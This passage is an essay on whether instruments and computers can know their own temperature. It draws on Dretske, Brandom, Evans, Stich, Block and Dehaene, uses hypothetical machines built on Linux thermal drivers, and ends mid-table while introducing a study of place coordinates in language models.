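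Unlike Truetemp, she has learned to use her implant, comparing what she hears with what she sees and with what people tell her. In *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties* (2004), James Beebe argues that Lehrer left too much out of his story and that readers fill the gaps with mistaken assumptions. Drawing on studies of real patients who acquired new perceptual faculties, he concludes that Truetemp's brain would have had to change in many other ways for the tempucomp to give him beliefs at all. With those changes, he would be less like someone who receives thoughts from nowhere and more like someone with an extra sense.

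The judgement that Truetemp doesn't know is also less stable than Lehrer's "surely" suggests. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, asked people about the case after showing them other cases. People were less willing to say that Truetemp knows just after seeing a clear case of knowledge, and more willing just after seeing a clear case of ignorance. This makes the case weaker evidence against reliabilism, though it doesn't support reliabilism. Belief may be all that the thermometer lacks if Truetemp knows, but otherwise it lacks something else too.

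### Dretske's definition of information

Armstrong left the connection between a thermometer and the temperature to the laws of nature. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his 1981 book, defined it with a probability. A signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1$$

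Here $k$ is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal and $k$ together must make it certain that $s$ is $F$, but $k$ alone must not.

Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 15 to 22 °C. There are eight possibilities, so the actual temperature generates $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information. (A throw of a die, with six possibilities, generates about 2.6.) The talking thermometer announces "eighteen", and it never does so at any other temperature. The announcement therefore carries the information that the room is at 18 °C. It also carries every weaker piece of information that follows:

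| Information carried by "eighteen" | Temperatures left open | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The room is at 18 °C | 1 of 8 | 3 |
| The room is at 17 or 18 °C | 2 of 8 | 2 |
| The temperature is an even number | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| The room is below 20 °C | 5 of 8 | 0.68 |

A cheaper thermometer announces "eighteen" at both 17 and 18 °C, and pairs the other temperatures in the same way. Its announcement carries only two bits of information, that the room is at either 17 or 18 °C. If the listener already knows that the room isn't at 17 °C, the announcement gives her the information that it is at 18 °C.

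A third thermometer is right 94% of the time, and its errors fall evenly on the other seven temperatures. On average it transmits about 2.5 of the 3 bits, more than the cheap one. But after it announces "eighteen", all eight temperatures are still possible, so by Dretske's definition the announcement carries no information about the temperature. Mutual information, the measure Yetman uses for tracking, is an average over many signals. Dretske wanted to say what someone can learn from a single signal, and he thought an average could not do that.

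Dretske's insistence on a probability of 1 looks extreme, but he gave three arguments for it. First, if someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you don't know from the bag's contents alone that the ball is red. Second, a lower threshold would break chains of communication. With a threshold of 0.9, a thermometer's reading could give a nurse the temperature with probability 0.91, and the nurse's report could give a doctor the reading with probability 0.91, but the doctor's chance of getting the temperature right would be about 0.83, which is below the threshold. This would violate what Dretske called the xerox principle, the rule that information survives perfect copying. Third, we couldn't always combine two pieces of information, because two facts that each have a probability of 0.91 may have a much lower probability of both being true.

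In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, Patrick Suppes described the requirement as a mistake, though one that didn't undermine the general plan. The obvious worry is that no real thermometer meets the requirement, since wires corrode and springs weaken. Dretske replied that when we say what an instrument measures, we always treat some conditions as fixed, just as we call a refrigerator empty without counting the air. He called these channel conditions and ignored their possible failures when calculating the probabilities.

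It is not always clear which circumstances to hold fixed when judging whether a thermometer is reliable. The blog post *What does it take for something to be a perfectly reliable indicator* describes a thermometer that displays a random temperature whenever an aeroplane passes nearby. When no plane is near, the display would have been different if the temperature had been different, so the thermometer passes one natural test of reliability. Yet someone who lives under a flight path shouldn't trust it. The philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Insights and Blindspots of Reliabilism*, makes a similar point with an example of Goldman's. A man looks at a real barn in a county that also has 999 convincing barn facades. He is a poor judge of barns if we count only the county, a good one if we count the whole state, where nearly all barns are real, and perhaps a poor one again if we count the whole country.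 Brandom argues that nothing in the world determines which area we should count. So the claim that a thermometer is reliable depends partly on a choice of circumstances. The same is true of the claim that a friend's eyesight is reliable, so this doesn't put the thermometer at a disadvantage.

### Why instruments have no beliefs

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. The property of the signal that carries the information must itself produce the belief. If a friend has promised to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again, you know that he has arrived only if that pattern convinces you. If any knock would have convinced you, and other people might be knocking, you don't know. Similarly, a woman who believes that the room is at 18 °C because the thermometer announced "eighteen" can know it, but not if any sound from the thermometer would have led her to that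 belief. The definition doesn't require the believer to have reasons, so Truetemp appears to know the temperature by this definition.

The thermometer does not meet the definition because, according to Dretske, such instruments have no beliefs. His explanation starts from the information nested in the announcement. "Eighteen" carries the weaker pieces of information in the table, along with the information that the sensor has a certain resistance and that the chip received a certain voltage. A belief is more selective. A woman can believe that the room is below 20 °C without believing that it is at 18, and hardly anyone who believes that it is at 18 has a belief about a resistor. The thermometer's state carries all this information together, and nothing in the way it works responds to the temperature as opposed to the resistance or the voltage.

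Dretske held that a mind extracts one piece of information by discarding the rest, a process he called digitalization. Someone who glances around a crowded room may see 28 people without coming to believe that there are 28. The number is in her visual experience, as it would be in a photograph, but she hasn't extracted it. A program that recognises the letter A likewise has to discard the size, colour and slant of each example and produce the same internal state for all of them. A machine that only passed on what it received would recognise nothing, and Dretske called it "a sophisticated transducer".

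The talking thermometer discards some information by rounding, since it announces "eighteen" at both 17.8 and 18.3 °C, but this isn't enough for belief because the temperature is still tied to the resistance. A person can come to believe that a room is cold by feeling it on her skin, seeing ice on the window, hearing her child complain, or reading a message from the landlord. Dretske pointed out that such inputs may have no physical property in common and are united by the information they carry. The thermometer has only one route from the air to the loudspeaker, and that route can be described entirely in terms of the resistance. Dennett's enriched thermostat gains content for its beliefs partly by acquiring more such routes.

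Dretske also required learning. On his theory, an internal structure becomes a concept when, as a creature learns, it acquires the job of carrying a certain kind of information. If the structure later occurs when things are not as it represents them, the creature has a false belief. When a thermometer is calibrated in a factory, only the engineer learns, so this requirement excludes the thermometer. It gives no reason to exclude a machine that learns.

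In *Machines and the mental* (1985) Dretske extended the denial to computers. He argued that even the most sophisticated computers lack something essential to being a rational agent, whereas he himself lacked only particular skills and knowledge. A computer's symbols mean something to the people who use it, he said, but that meaning does not help to explain what the computer does with them. If we swap two of the thermometer's recordings, so that it plays "forty" at 18 °C, the thermometer works exactly as before and only its listeners are misled. By contrast, a woman who came to believe that her living room was at 40 °C would open the windows and call a doctor for her elderly father.

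### Giving and asking for reasons

For Wilfrid Sellars, the thermometer lacks a speaker's ability to justify what she says. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he argued that a report such as "This is green" must be a reliable sign of something green, as a thermometer's reading is a reliable sign of the temperature. But Sellars thought the report expresses knowledge only if the speaker also recognises that her saying it is a good reason to believe that the thing is green. To describe someone as knowing is to place her in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say.

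Brandom developed this view with the example of a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as a person who says the same words. But the person also commits herself to the claim that the thing is coloured, rules out that it is green, and can defend her claim by pointing out that the thing is scarlet. Brandom describes this as making a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons. In his view, a response with no such connections to other claims is not a belief. Iron reliably rusts in wet places and land mines reliably explode under a heavy weight, but neither applies a concept. He adds that a reliabilist who refuses to distinguish such responses from beliefs is talking about something other than knowledge.

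Brandom accepts that people sometimes know things they can't give reasons for. He imagines an expert on Central American pottery who can tell Toltec fragments from Aztec ones at a glance. She distrusts these impressions and always runs chemical tests, but her colleagues have noticed that they are reliable. When the tests confirm an impression, her colleagues can reasonably say that she knew all along. By the same reasoning, Truetemp might know the temperature too. Lehrer and Brandom both require more than a thermometer's accuracy, but they can disagree about Truetemp because Brandom's main requirement is about what it takes to have a belief.

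He argues that such cases must be exceptions. If a whole community never gave reasons for anything, its members could not regard one another as reliable, because to regard someone as reliable is to treat what she says as a reason for believing it. They might respond accurately to their surroundings, and an outsider could use them as measuring instruments, but they would draw no conclusions from what they or their neighbours said. It is hard to see what would make their responses beliefs. The same would be true of a group of talking thermometers, even if each announced the temperature correctly.

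The usual objection is that this standard excludes infants and animals. A one-year-old who pulls her hand back from a radiator seems to know that it is hot, and a dog seems to know that its owner is at the door. Neither can justify anything, and Dretske dropped the justification condition partly to allow for knowledge in animals. Brandom accepts that creatures outside the practice of reasoning have know-how without knowing *that* anything is so, and he describes children who learn to sort lollipops by colour before they are ready to believe that one is purple. Many people will reject a theory of knowledge that has this consequence.

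The objection is convincing against the demand that a knower be able to state reasons, but less so against the idea that beliefs have to bear on one another. A dog that hears a car may run to the front door, but stay where it is if its owner is already in the kitchen. What it hears and what it sees jointly affect what it does, although it never defends a claim. The weaker requirement of flexible use would count the dog, and probably the child, as knowers. It would still exclude the thermometer, which has only one kind of response, and the parrot's "That's red", though perhaps not other things the parrot does, such as finding food.

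### The thermometer and the friend

Suppose a friend comes in from the next room and says it is 18 °C in there. We may have better evidence for trusting a thermometer than for trusting the friend, because we can test the thermometer in ice water and boiling water, and most people's guesses are off by several degrees. White (2009), in *On treating oneself and others as thermometers*, says that I treat you as a thermometer when I use your beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. If I treat both of us this way, he notes, it seems that I can trust my own opinion over yours only if I already have reason to think I am more reliable. People routinely use others' beliefs as indicators when they ask strangers for directions. Brandom suggests that this need to rely on what others tell us is why we care about knowledge as well as truth. It would also explain why we so readily say "the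 thermometer knows", since the thermometer serves the same need.

But evidence that a source is reliable is different from evidence that it has beliefs, and we have far more evidence that the friend has beliefs. We may never have tested her estimate of a temperature, but we have seen her act on thousands of other things she found out. She can also tell us whether the room is warm enough for the baby or too warm for the cheese, and whether she looked at a thermometer or guessed. If someone mentions that the window has been open all night in January, she may go back and check. We can open up the thermometer and establish that it does none of this, so we are not equally uncertain about whether each has beliefs.

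The thermometer's state tracks the temperature and determines which recording it plays. People who hear the recording can use it for many purposes, but the purposes are all theirs, and a recorded explanation ("My sensor reads eighteen") would only give them another phrase to interpret. If a child puts the thermometer in the freezer, it will announce "minus eighteen", and a person will have to notice that this isn't the temperature of the kitchen. So "it knows the temperature" is a metaphor in the ordinary sense of "know", though a more tempting one than for the thermostat because the output is in words. In Dretske's technical vocabulary, we can say literally that the announcement carries the information that the room is at 18 °C.

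## A computer that reports its own temperature

Unlike a talking thermometer, a computer uses its own temperature readings. When its processor gets hot, it speeds up a fan and slows the processor down. Engineers can write software that uses the readings in other ways, so we can add uses one at a time and ask when, if ever, the computer begins to know how hot it is.

### From the sensor to the screen

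A modern processor contains several temperature sensors. In the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors, Intel (2026) explains that these sensors output a distance below the processor's maximum operating temperature, not the temperature itself. If the maximum is 100 °C and the processor is at 71 °C, the register holds 29. Software has to look up the maximum in another register and subtract:

$$T = T_{\max} - d = 100 - 29 = 71$$

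The sensors report nothing above the maximum, so a processor at 104 °C gives the same reading as one at 100 °C.

On a Linux computer, a small program called a driver does the subtraction. Marek's *Kernel driver coretemp* describes the driver for Intel's sensors, which makes the result available in a file in thousandths of a degree, so 71 °C becomes 71000. A monitoring program reads the file, divides by a thousand and displays "71 °C".

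The temperature on the screen can be wrong even when the register correctly records how far the processor is below its maximum temperature. Some older Intel processors don't store that maximum, so the driver takes it from a table or works it out by rules of thumb. For one server chip, the Xeon E5220, Marek lists both 70 and 90 °C. With 29 in the register, the screen would show 41 °C if the driver used the lower maximum and 61 °C if it used the higher one.

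On AMD processors, it is harder to say what the number represents. Many of them report a value called Tctl, which the system uses to control cooling. *Kernel driver k10temp*, in the Linux kernel documentation, quotes AMD's manual, which calls Tctl "a non-physical temperature on an arbitrary scale". Some models report the real temperature of the silicon separately. The system uses Tctl to tell how close the processor is to needing full cooling, so Tctl represents that closeness, and a Tctl of 71 would not be an error if the silicon were at 61 °C. For some other AMD sensors, the conversion to degrees comes from an independent software project. Ladisch and Roeck (2009) note in the driver's source code, *k10temp.c*, that no datasheet confirms this conversion, but that experiments suggest the values are reasonable. People ran those experiments and judged the readings without the computer taking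 any part in the judgment.

The computer uses its temperature readings in several ways. A circuit inside the processor lowers the processor's speed and voltage when any sensor reaches the maximum. If that isn't enough, the circuit stops the clock for three quarters of every 32-microsecond cycle. According to Intel (2026), the circuit is always on and needs no driver or other software. The operating system also responds. *Generic Thermal Sysfs driver How To* (Thomas and Zhang, 2008) gives an example in which a fan starts at 70 °C, the processor slows down at 80 °C, and the whole computer shuts down at 100 °C.

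To test the cooling responses, a Linux user can write a false temperature into a special file, which is the kind of intervention that separates use from mere tracking. The Linux kernel documentation's *sysfs class thermal* warns that a flood of false low values can disable the cooling policy. The operating system's cooling therefore depends on the number, whatever the actual temperature. The circuit inside the processor doesn't go through the operating system, so it would presumably still slow the processor at 100 °C, acting on the true temperature while the operating system acted on the false one.

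### Four versions of the machine

Consider a simpler computer with one sensor and a maximum temperature of 100 °C. An engineer writes four sets of software for it, each of which does everything the previous one does and more. We'll call the resulting machines the display, the governor, the planner and the checker.

The display shows the reading on its screen. It is a talking thermometer without the voice.

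The governor also slows the processor when the reading passes 90 °C. It is a thermostat that controls a processor instead of a furnace, so its reading affects the temperature it tracks.

The planner also keeps the reading in a common store, together with other facts, such as which jobs are waiting and how much power each will draw. Suppose a user asks "Could you run this for an hour?" about a job that will draw another 30 watts. At the fan's normal speed, each extra watt eventually warms the processor by half a degree, so the software calculates

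$$T_{\text{later}} = T_{\text{now}} + 0.5\,\Delta P + \Delta T_{\text{room}} = 71 + 15 + 0 = 86$$

and answers yes. If the user adds that the air conditioning is about to go off and the room will warm by 15 degrees, the forecast becomes 101 °C. The planner can then put the job off until the night, or display a request to be moved somewhere cooler.

The checker also estimates the temperature without using the sensor. In a room at 25 °C, with the processor drawing 92 watts and the fan at its normal speed, the estimate is 25 + 0.5 × 92 = 71 °C, which agrees with the reading.

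Now the sensor sticks at 41. The low reading slows the fan, so each watt warms the processor by 0.75 degrees instead of 0.5, and the processor heats up to 25 + 0.75 × 92 = 94 °C.

| Machine | Working sensor, processor at 71 °C | Sensor stuck at 41, processor at 94 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Display | shows "71 °C" | shows "41 °C" |
| Governor | runs at full speed | runs at full speed, though it should slow down |
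| Planner | accepts the job and forecasts 86 °C | accepts the job and forecasts 56 °C |
| Checker | accepts the job and forecasts 86 °C | refuses the job and reports a faulty sensor |

### Evans's rat

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued that a belief must be able to serve indefinitely many projects. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains the argument with Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food because it was once sick after eating it. A woman who believes the food is poisonous may avoid it too, but depending on her other beliefs and what she wants, she may also keep it away from her family, serve it to them, take a little every day to build up resistance, or take just enough to get out of an obligation. The rat can only avoid the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it sick and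 it now stays away. Wright thinks we would be tempted to reconsider if the rat moved some of the food to a rival's feeding place and put a little in the experimenter's tea.

The governor is in the rat's position. Its reading has one effect, so "it believes that it is too hot" adds nothing to "it slows down above 90". More effects of the same kind wouldn't change this. The computer that Thomas and Zhang describe can run a fan, slow down or shut down, but each response is triggered at its own fixed temperature. Combining several pieces of information isn't enough either. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Naming and data format standards for sysfs files*, several temperature sensors may control one fan, and the chip then usually picks the fastest speed required by any sensor's reading. This is still a fixed rule that can affect only the fan's speed.

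The planner looks better, but its behaviour so far fits two designs. An engineer could write separate rules for scheduling, answering questions and requesting a move, so that the planner could use its temperature reading in only those three ways. Or she could write software that works out what to do from the contents of the store and whatever goal the owner sets. We can find out which she did by changing the goal. If the owner wants silence, software of the second kind should turn down the same job at the same 71 °C, because the fan would have to speed up. If the owner is in a freezing flat and wants the computer to act as a heater, it should run jobs nobody needs. If the planner does both without new rules, it can use its reading for goals that the engineer never listed.

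The philosopher John Campbell raised a difficulty for Evans that also bears on machines. Someone may know the plot of *Bleak House* and have very little use for it. Wright replies that even this knowledge combines with the person's other beliefs and desires. She can tell the story, lie about the ending, or keep quiet to avoid spoiling it. On this view, a belief can concern a narrow subject as long as what the believer does with it varies with her other beliefs and desires, so a computer could have knowledge even if all of it concerned heat and power.

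### The generality constraint

Evans's better-known requirement is the generality constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* states it, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G* or *H*, and that *b* or *c* is *F*, for some reasonable range of things and properties. A person who can think that the processor is hot can also think that the processor is noisy and that the disk is hot. The display has many possible readings, but they all concern the processor's temperature, so it has no state that stands for the disk being at 71 °C.

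Adding more sensors may not satisfy the constraint, because a machine with a hundred separate readings may have no more structure than a machine with one. Evans described the relevant difference in how people understand sentences. His example, as Wright presents it, is a language with ten names and ten predicates, which can form 100 sentences. One speaker might have 100 separate abilities, one for each sentence. Another might have 20 underlying states, one for each word, and use two of them to understand any sentence. There would be evidence for the second description if a speaker understood new sentences as soon as she had met their parts, or if losing a word through illness or forgetfulness tended to make her lose all ten sentences that contain it.

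The same evidence is available for machines. Suppose the planner handles ten components and ten properties, and we install an eleventh component, a second disk. If the planner can immediately forecast the disk's temperature, schedule jobs around it and answer questions about it, it probably represents components and properties separately, but if an engineer has to write ten new rules, the planner probably doesn't.

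However, a spreadsheet with a row for each component and a column for each property can also represent every combination, and nobody would say it has thoughts. The constraint is only a necessary condition on thinking, so meeting it does little to show that a machine thinks. *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to two arguments for Evans's strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one, so a machine that cannot represent a few odd combinations may still have thoughts about the rest.

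Evans also held that a causal link between a belief and a thing isn't enough to make the belief about that thing, as Grush reports in *Understanding Evans*. Linux computers illustrate this. Motherboard makers wire the sensors differently, and no standard guarantees that the second temperature sensor is the one on the processor, so someone has to supply the labels in a configuration file. A computer that displays "temp2: 41" has a causal link to some spot inside its case, but which spot may be recorded only in a paper manual. The planner could identify the processor's sensor by running a heavy job and checking which number rises. It would then have a way to pick out the processor that didn't depend on anyone's label.

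### Beliefs and isolated states

Much of what goes on in a person's mind carries information without being a belief. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls psychological states *subdoxastic* if they help to cause beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves. In one of his examples, Bela Julesz showed each eye of his subjects a pattern of random dots. When Julesz shifted a patch of dots sideways in one of the patterns, the subjects saw the patch in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but the subjects didn't know about it and could say only that some dots looked nearer.

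Stich finds two differences between such states and beliefs. The first is access, since a normal adult can report her beliefs and become conscious of them. The second is what he calls inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A woman who believes that the processor is above 70 °C, and who learns that the cat only sleeps on the air vent when the processor is above 70 °C and the door is shut, may check the door when she sees the cat. The measurement of the shifted dots contributes only to seeing depth.

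The second difference matters because the first doesn't always separate the cases. In an experiment by Eckhard Hess, men found a woman more attractive in a photograph retouched to enlarge her pupils, but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked. Stich doesn't think this would mean they had believed all along that the pupils were larger. He suggests that the question would have led them to form a new belief, and that their earlier state was not a belief because it was isolated from their other beliefs.

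The circuit that slows an Intel processor is a clear case of isolation, because its response doesn't depend on what any program has calculated or stored. We might say that the circuit registers the heat but the computer doesn't. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, describes a similar choice between attributing a state to a whole person and attributing it to some part of her. Here it is easy to choose the part, because a computer could slow down at 100 °C while every program on it used a false reading of 40 °C.

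The display raises a different problem for Stich's two criteria, because it reports its reading but draws no conclusions from it. A blog post also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* tests Stich's proposal on an imaginary person in roughly this position. She can become conscious of a certain rule of grammar and is disposed to judge that it holds. She also believes that if it holds, Noam Chomsky is mistaken, but she isn't disposed to conclude that he is. It is hard to say whether she believes the rule, mainly because she is conscious of it. Nobody has given us a reason to think that the display is conscious of anything. If it isn't, its "access" amounts to printing a number, and any case that it believes its reading has to rest on inferential integration.

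Whether the planner meets that standard depends on how general its reasoning is. A program that can only forecast heat could not use the fact about the cat. Software that can draw conclusions by combining the reading with new facts of any kind would be promiscuous in Stich's sense.

### Access and blindsight

The American philosopher Ned Block built Stich's idea into an account of one kind of consciousness. In a 1995 paper he separated *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it, from *access consciousness*. A state is access-conscious when its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He didn't think the speech condition was strictly necessary, because he wanted to allow for access-conscious states in animals that cannot talk.

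"Poised" means that the information is ready for use, whether or not anyone is using it now. *Notes on Self-Awareness* (McCarthy, 2004) describes a similar state. An agent is "subaware" of a fact if the fact is absent from its short-term memory but comes to mind when the agent considers an action for which it matters. The planner can be subaware of its temperature if it retrieves the reading only when a job arrives.

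Information can be accessible to a program without being poised for use in it. Linux lets every program on the computer read its temperature files, but the calendar and the word processor contain nothing that could use a temperature.

People with *blindsight*, a rare condition, have visual information without normal access to it. Damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, can cause it. Patients say that they are blind in part of their visual field, but the neuroscientists Dehaene, Lau and Kouider (2017) report in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* that these patients can locate things there when asked to. They can't report seeing anything, and they can't judge how well they are doing because they believe that they are only guessing. Block discussed the observation that a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of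 water in the blind part of his field.

Most of us would hesitate to say that such a patient knows where the light is when he points to it correctly, though his pointing may be quite reliable. His case therefore supports the idea that reliable information with one use is not enough for knowledge, even in someone who undoubtedly knows many other things. The governor is like him in that its reading guides a single response. The display is closer to the reverse, since it gives a report but controls no action, and neither device has what Block calls access.

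Block also imagined a *superblindsighted* patient who learns to prompt himself to guess. After enough practice, information about the blind field simply comes to his mind, and he uses it as he uses anything else he knows, still without any visual experience. No actual patient is known to be like this, but the description seems coherent. He resembles Lehrer's Truetemp, whose accurate thoughts about the temperature also simply come to mind, but unlike Truetemp, he remembers his training and can check his guesses by turning his head. Most people would probably say that he knows there is a glass on the left. If they are right, knowledge of a thing requires access to information about it but no experience of it, and the planner's lack of any feeling of warmth wouldn't count against its knowing the temperature.

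### The car that passes the petrol station

Dehaene and colleagues start with a driver who notices that her fuel light is on. She considers how far she can go, looks for a petrol station and perhaps drives more gently. The light changes nothing else in the car. The engine burns fuel at the same rate, and the car passes petrol stations that may well be marked on its own satellite map.

They explain the difference with three levels of processing, which they number from zero:

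| Level | What happens | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| C0, unconscious processing | Specialised processes work separately | An unnoticed "4" helps someone to read the word "four" that follows |
| C1, global availability | The brain selects one piece of information and shares it among its processes | The driver sees the light and changes her plans |
| C2, self-monitoring | The brain represents its own processing and how reliable it is | A one-and-a-half-year-old asks a parent for help when likely to choose the wrong box |

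C1 and C2 can occur separately. Typists slow down after mistakes they did not consciously notice, which is C2 without C1. People also vividly recall things that never happened, which is C1 without accurate C2.

The car's fuel light and the governor's reading are both at C0. A car with C1 would share its fuel information with its map and engine control, and one with C2 would also track which of its parts were working and what each could do. Dehaene told the radio host Bob Hirshon that such a car would care about the light, because "it would know that it's relevant", and that it might use less fuel and stop at the next station. He gave no separate argument for the word "know", but the actions he listed are the ones that flexible use of the information would produce.

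C1, as Dehaene and colleagues describe it, requires more than knowledge does. They argue that in the brain, one item at a time wins a competition and becomes available everywhere, in an all-or-none way. For example, two clashing pictures, one shown to each eye, alternate in a person's awareness instead of blending. The planner's store can hold a thousand readings at once with no competition between them. This may be a reason to deny that the planner is conscious, but it doesn't count against knowledge, which depends on availability. Only conscious thought has to deal with one thing at a time, and people know countless things that they aren't thinking about.

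Critics replied in January 2018 that Dehaene and colleagues had addressed the wrong questions about consciousness. They argued that whether a machine is conscious depends on whether it has subjective experiences, such as feeling emotions or sensing colours and smells, and that neither global availability nor self-monitoring is necessary or sufficient for that. They also objected that the theory assumes consciousness depends on the front of the brain, which other scientists dispute. Dehaene and colleagues had set aside the question of what experience is like, noting only that people who lose C1 and C2 for some information lose the experience too, as in blindsight. This correlation in human brains cannot show what would happen in a computer.

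This is a good objection to C1 and C2 as a theory of experience. It is much weaker against their use in an account of knowledge, which need not involve experience. The claim that machines mostly remain at C0 is a separate matter. It dates from 2017, and by 2026 researchers were looking for a workspace of this kind inside language models.

### Discounting a sensor

The checker's new ability belongs to C2. People may detect their own mistakes so quickly because two brain circuits process the same evidence and produce an error signal when their results differ. The checker also compares two results, a reading of 41 °C and an estimate of 94 °C.

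To decide which result to trust, the checker needs to know how often each kind of error happens. Suppose that one sensor in 1,000 is faulty, and that half of the faulty ones differ from the estimate by 50 degrees or more. Suppose also that a working sensor differs that much only once in 100,000 readings, when something is wrong with the power meter instead. The odds that the sensor is faulty are then

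$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.5}{0.999 \times 0.00001} \approx 50$$

or about 50 to 1, so the checker should rely on its estimate.

The checker uses the fan's speed only to work out how quickly heat is leaving the processor, so a slow fan raises the checker's temperature estimate. Fans usually slow down when processors cool, but here the sensor's false reading slowed the fan. Treating the fan's speed as separate evidence that the processor is cool would therefore count the sensor's reading twice.

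Real computers detect some sensor faults in cruder ways. Where the hardware allows it, Linux sets a fault flag for problems such as a broken connection, to mark the measurement as unreliable. The flag doesn't cover a sensor that works but gives wrong readings. The sensors on some early AMD processors may give inconsistent values, so the driver does not load on them unless the user forces it to. It identifies these processors only by the motherboard's socket type, so it can also reject a newer processor whose sensor is fine. AMD's engineers found the sensor fault, and the driver only applies a rule that somebody wrote in response.

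McCarthy thought that a machine should be able to represent this sort of limit for itself. His example is a machine $M$ with a broken sensor that knows, in situation $s$, that its battery might run low without its being aware of it:

$$\text{Knows}\big(M,\ \neg\forall s'\,[\text{LowBattery}(s') \rightarrow \text{Aware}(\text{LowBattery}(s'))],\ s\big)$$

He treated self-awareness as continuous with awareness of other things, so that being aware that you are hot is much like being aware that the room is hot. That seems right for computers. The checker learns its own temperature from a sensor and some physics, just as it might learn the temperature of a machine across the room, and it can be just as wrong about either.

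An engineer could write the checker's new ability as one more fixed rule, like a thermostat's: ignore the sensor if the two results differ by more than 20 degrees. A more flexible checker would also revisit whatever depended on the sensor. It would withdraw the answer "41 °C" that it gave ten minutes ago, reconsider the jobs it has accepted since the sensor stuck, and stop using the sensor's readings in its forecasts. People do something similar when they learn they have trusted a bad source, though seldom completely.

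Knowing a temperature doesn't require all this. A person who trusts a thermometer and never considers that it might be broken still knows that the room is at 18 °C if the thermometer is working. The planner's trust in its sensor is similar. But if the planner couldn't give up the reading when a user told it that the sensor was broken, that would count heavily against saying it knows the temperature, because a state that no evidence can change behaves less like a belief than like the strip in a thermostat.

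### Degrees of flexibility

One machine is clearly more flexible than another if it can do everything the other can and something more. We designed the four machines so that they could be ordered this way, but most comparisons are less clear. The planner can forecast its temperature but can't find food, whereas a dog can use what it hears to find food or its owner but can't forecast anything an hour ahead. Flexibility depends on how many tasks a piece of information can serve, how many other facts it can be combined with, and how readily it changes in response to evidence, and there is no rule for combining these into a single measure.

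People don't have perfect flexibility either. Stich concedes that nobody draws every conclusion that follows from her beliefs. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that both verbal and non-verbal states meet criteria such as inferential integration imperfectly. It holds that philosophers who count only the states we express in words as sophisticated enough to be beliefs overestimate the sophistication of verbal states and underestimate that of non-verbal ones. If belief required perfect integration, people would have no beliefs, so any workable standard has to accept less.

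Several of the accounts suggest where to draw the line. The all-or-none selection that Dehaene and colleagues describe would give a sharp line, but it marks when a person becomes conscious of something, not when she knows it. The strong version of the generality constraint would also give a fairly sharp line, if it were right, but it would put a spreadsheet on the same side as a person. Wright's version of Evans's argument draws the line where a system's states interact so much that we can no longer replace talk of a belief with a simple description of what the belief makes the system do. That is a good reason to draw a line there, though it leaves a wide range of borderline cases.

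A planner with a common store differs from the governor in a more definite way. With ten facts and ten tasks, a machine that has a separate rule for each pairing needs 100 rules, while one that stores each fact once and works out what each task requires needs only ten entries and ten procedures. We can tell the two apart by changing a single entry. If we replace 71 with 95 in the planner's store, its forecasts, schedule, answers and requests should all change to suit a processor at 95 °C, whereas in the machine with 100 rules we would have to make the change ten times. Engineers build many mixtures of the two designs, so this difference doesn't give us a sharp threshold, but it does give us a reason to classify the planner and the governor differently without picking a number of tasks.

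"It knows its temperature" is a metaphor when applied to the display or the governor. When it is applied to a planner that can take in new facts and goals, there is a serious case that it is literally true, because the planner's temperature reading is accurate, comes from a reliable sensor and plays much of the part that a belief plays in a person. Searle would reject this, since he denied that running a program is enough for understanding. Dretske would ask whether the reading got its role through the machine's own learning or only through the engineer's. Giving the planner more uses for the reading would not answer either philosopher. But if having a belief is a matter of how a state interacts with other states and with action, the planner knows its temperature while the sensor works and has a false belief about it when the sensor sticks.

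## A language model's coordinates for places

An engineer decided where the planner would store its temperature reading, so she can find the 71 and replace it with 95, whereas nobody decided where a language model should store the location of Cairo, or whether it should store it at all. But storing locations in some form could help a model predict text, because many facts in text depend on where places are, such as which cities get snow and how long the train takes between them.

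In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They found that a simple formula, called a probe, could estimate the latitude and longitude of thousands of places from the models' activations for the places' names. Newer models have replaced Llama-2, but the study is still a good example of what a probe can and can't establish.

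### Reading a map off the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark took the names and coordinates of 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places from a database built on Wikipedia. They left out places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. They ran each name through the model and saved the activation at the name's last token in every layer. In the largest version of Llama-2, which has 70 billion parameters, each activation is a list of 8,192 numbers.

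A linear probe for latitude multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that make this sum as small as possible over one part of the places:

$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared difference between each place's true latitude $y_i$ and the probe's prediction. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The researchers fit another probe for longitude in the same way, then test both on places they kept out of the fitting.

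Here is an invented example in which each activation has only two numbers. Fitting on Cairo, Oslo and Nairobi, with no penalty, gives $w = (10, -5)$ and $b = 15$:

| Place | Activation | True latitude | $10h_1 - 5h_2 + 15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo | (2, 1) | 30 | 30 |
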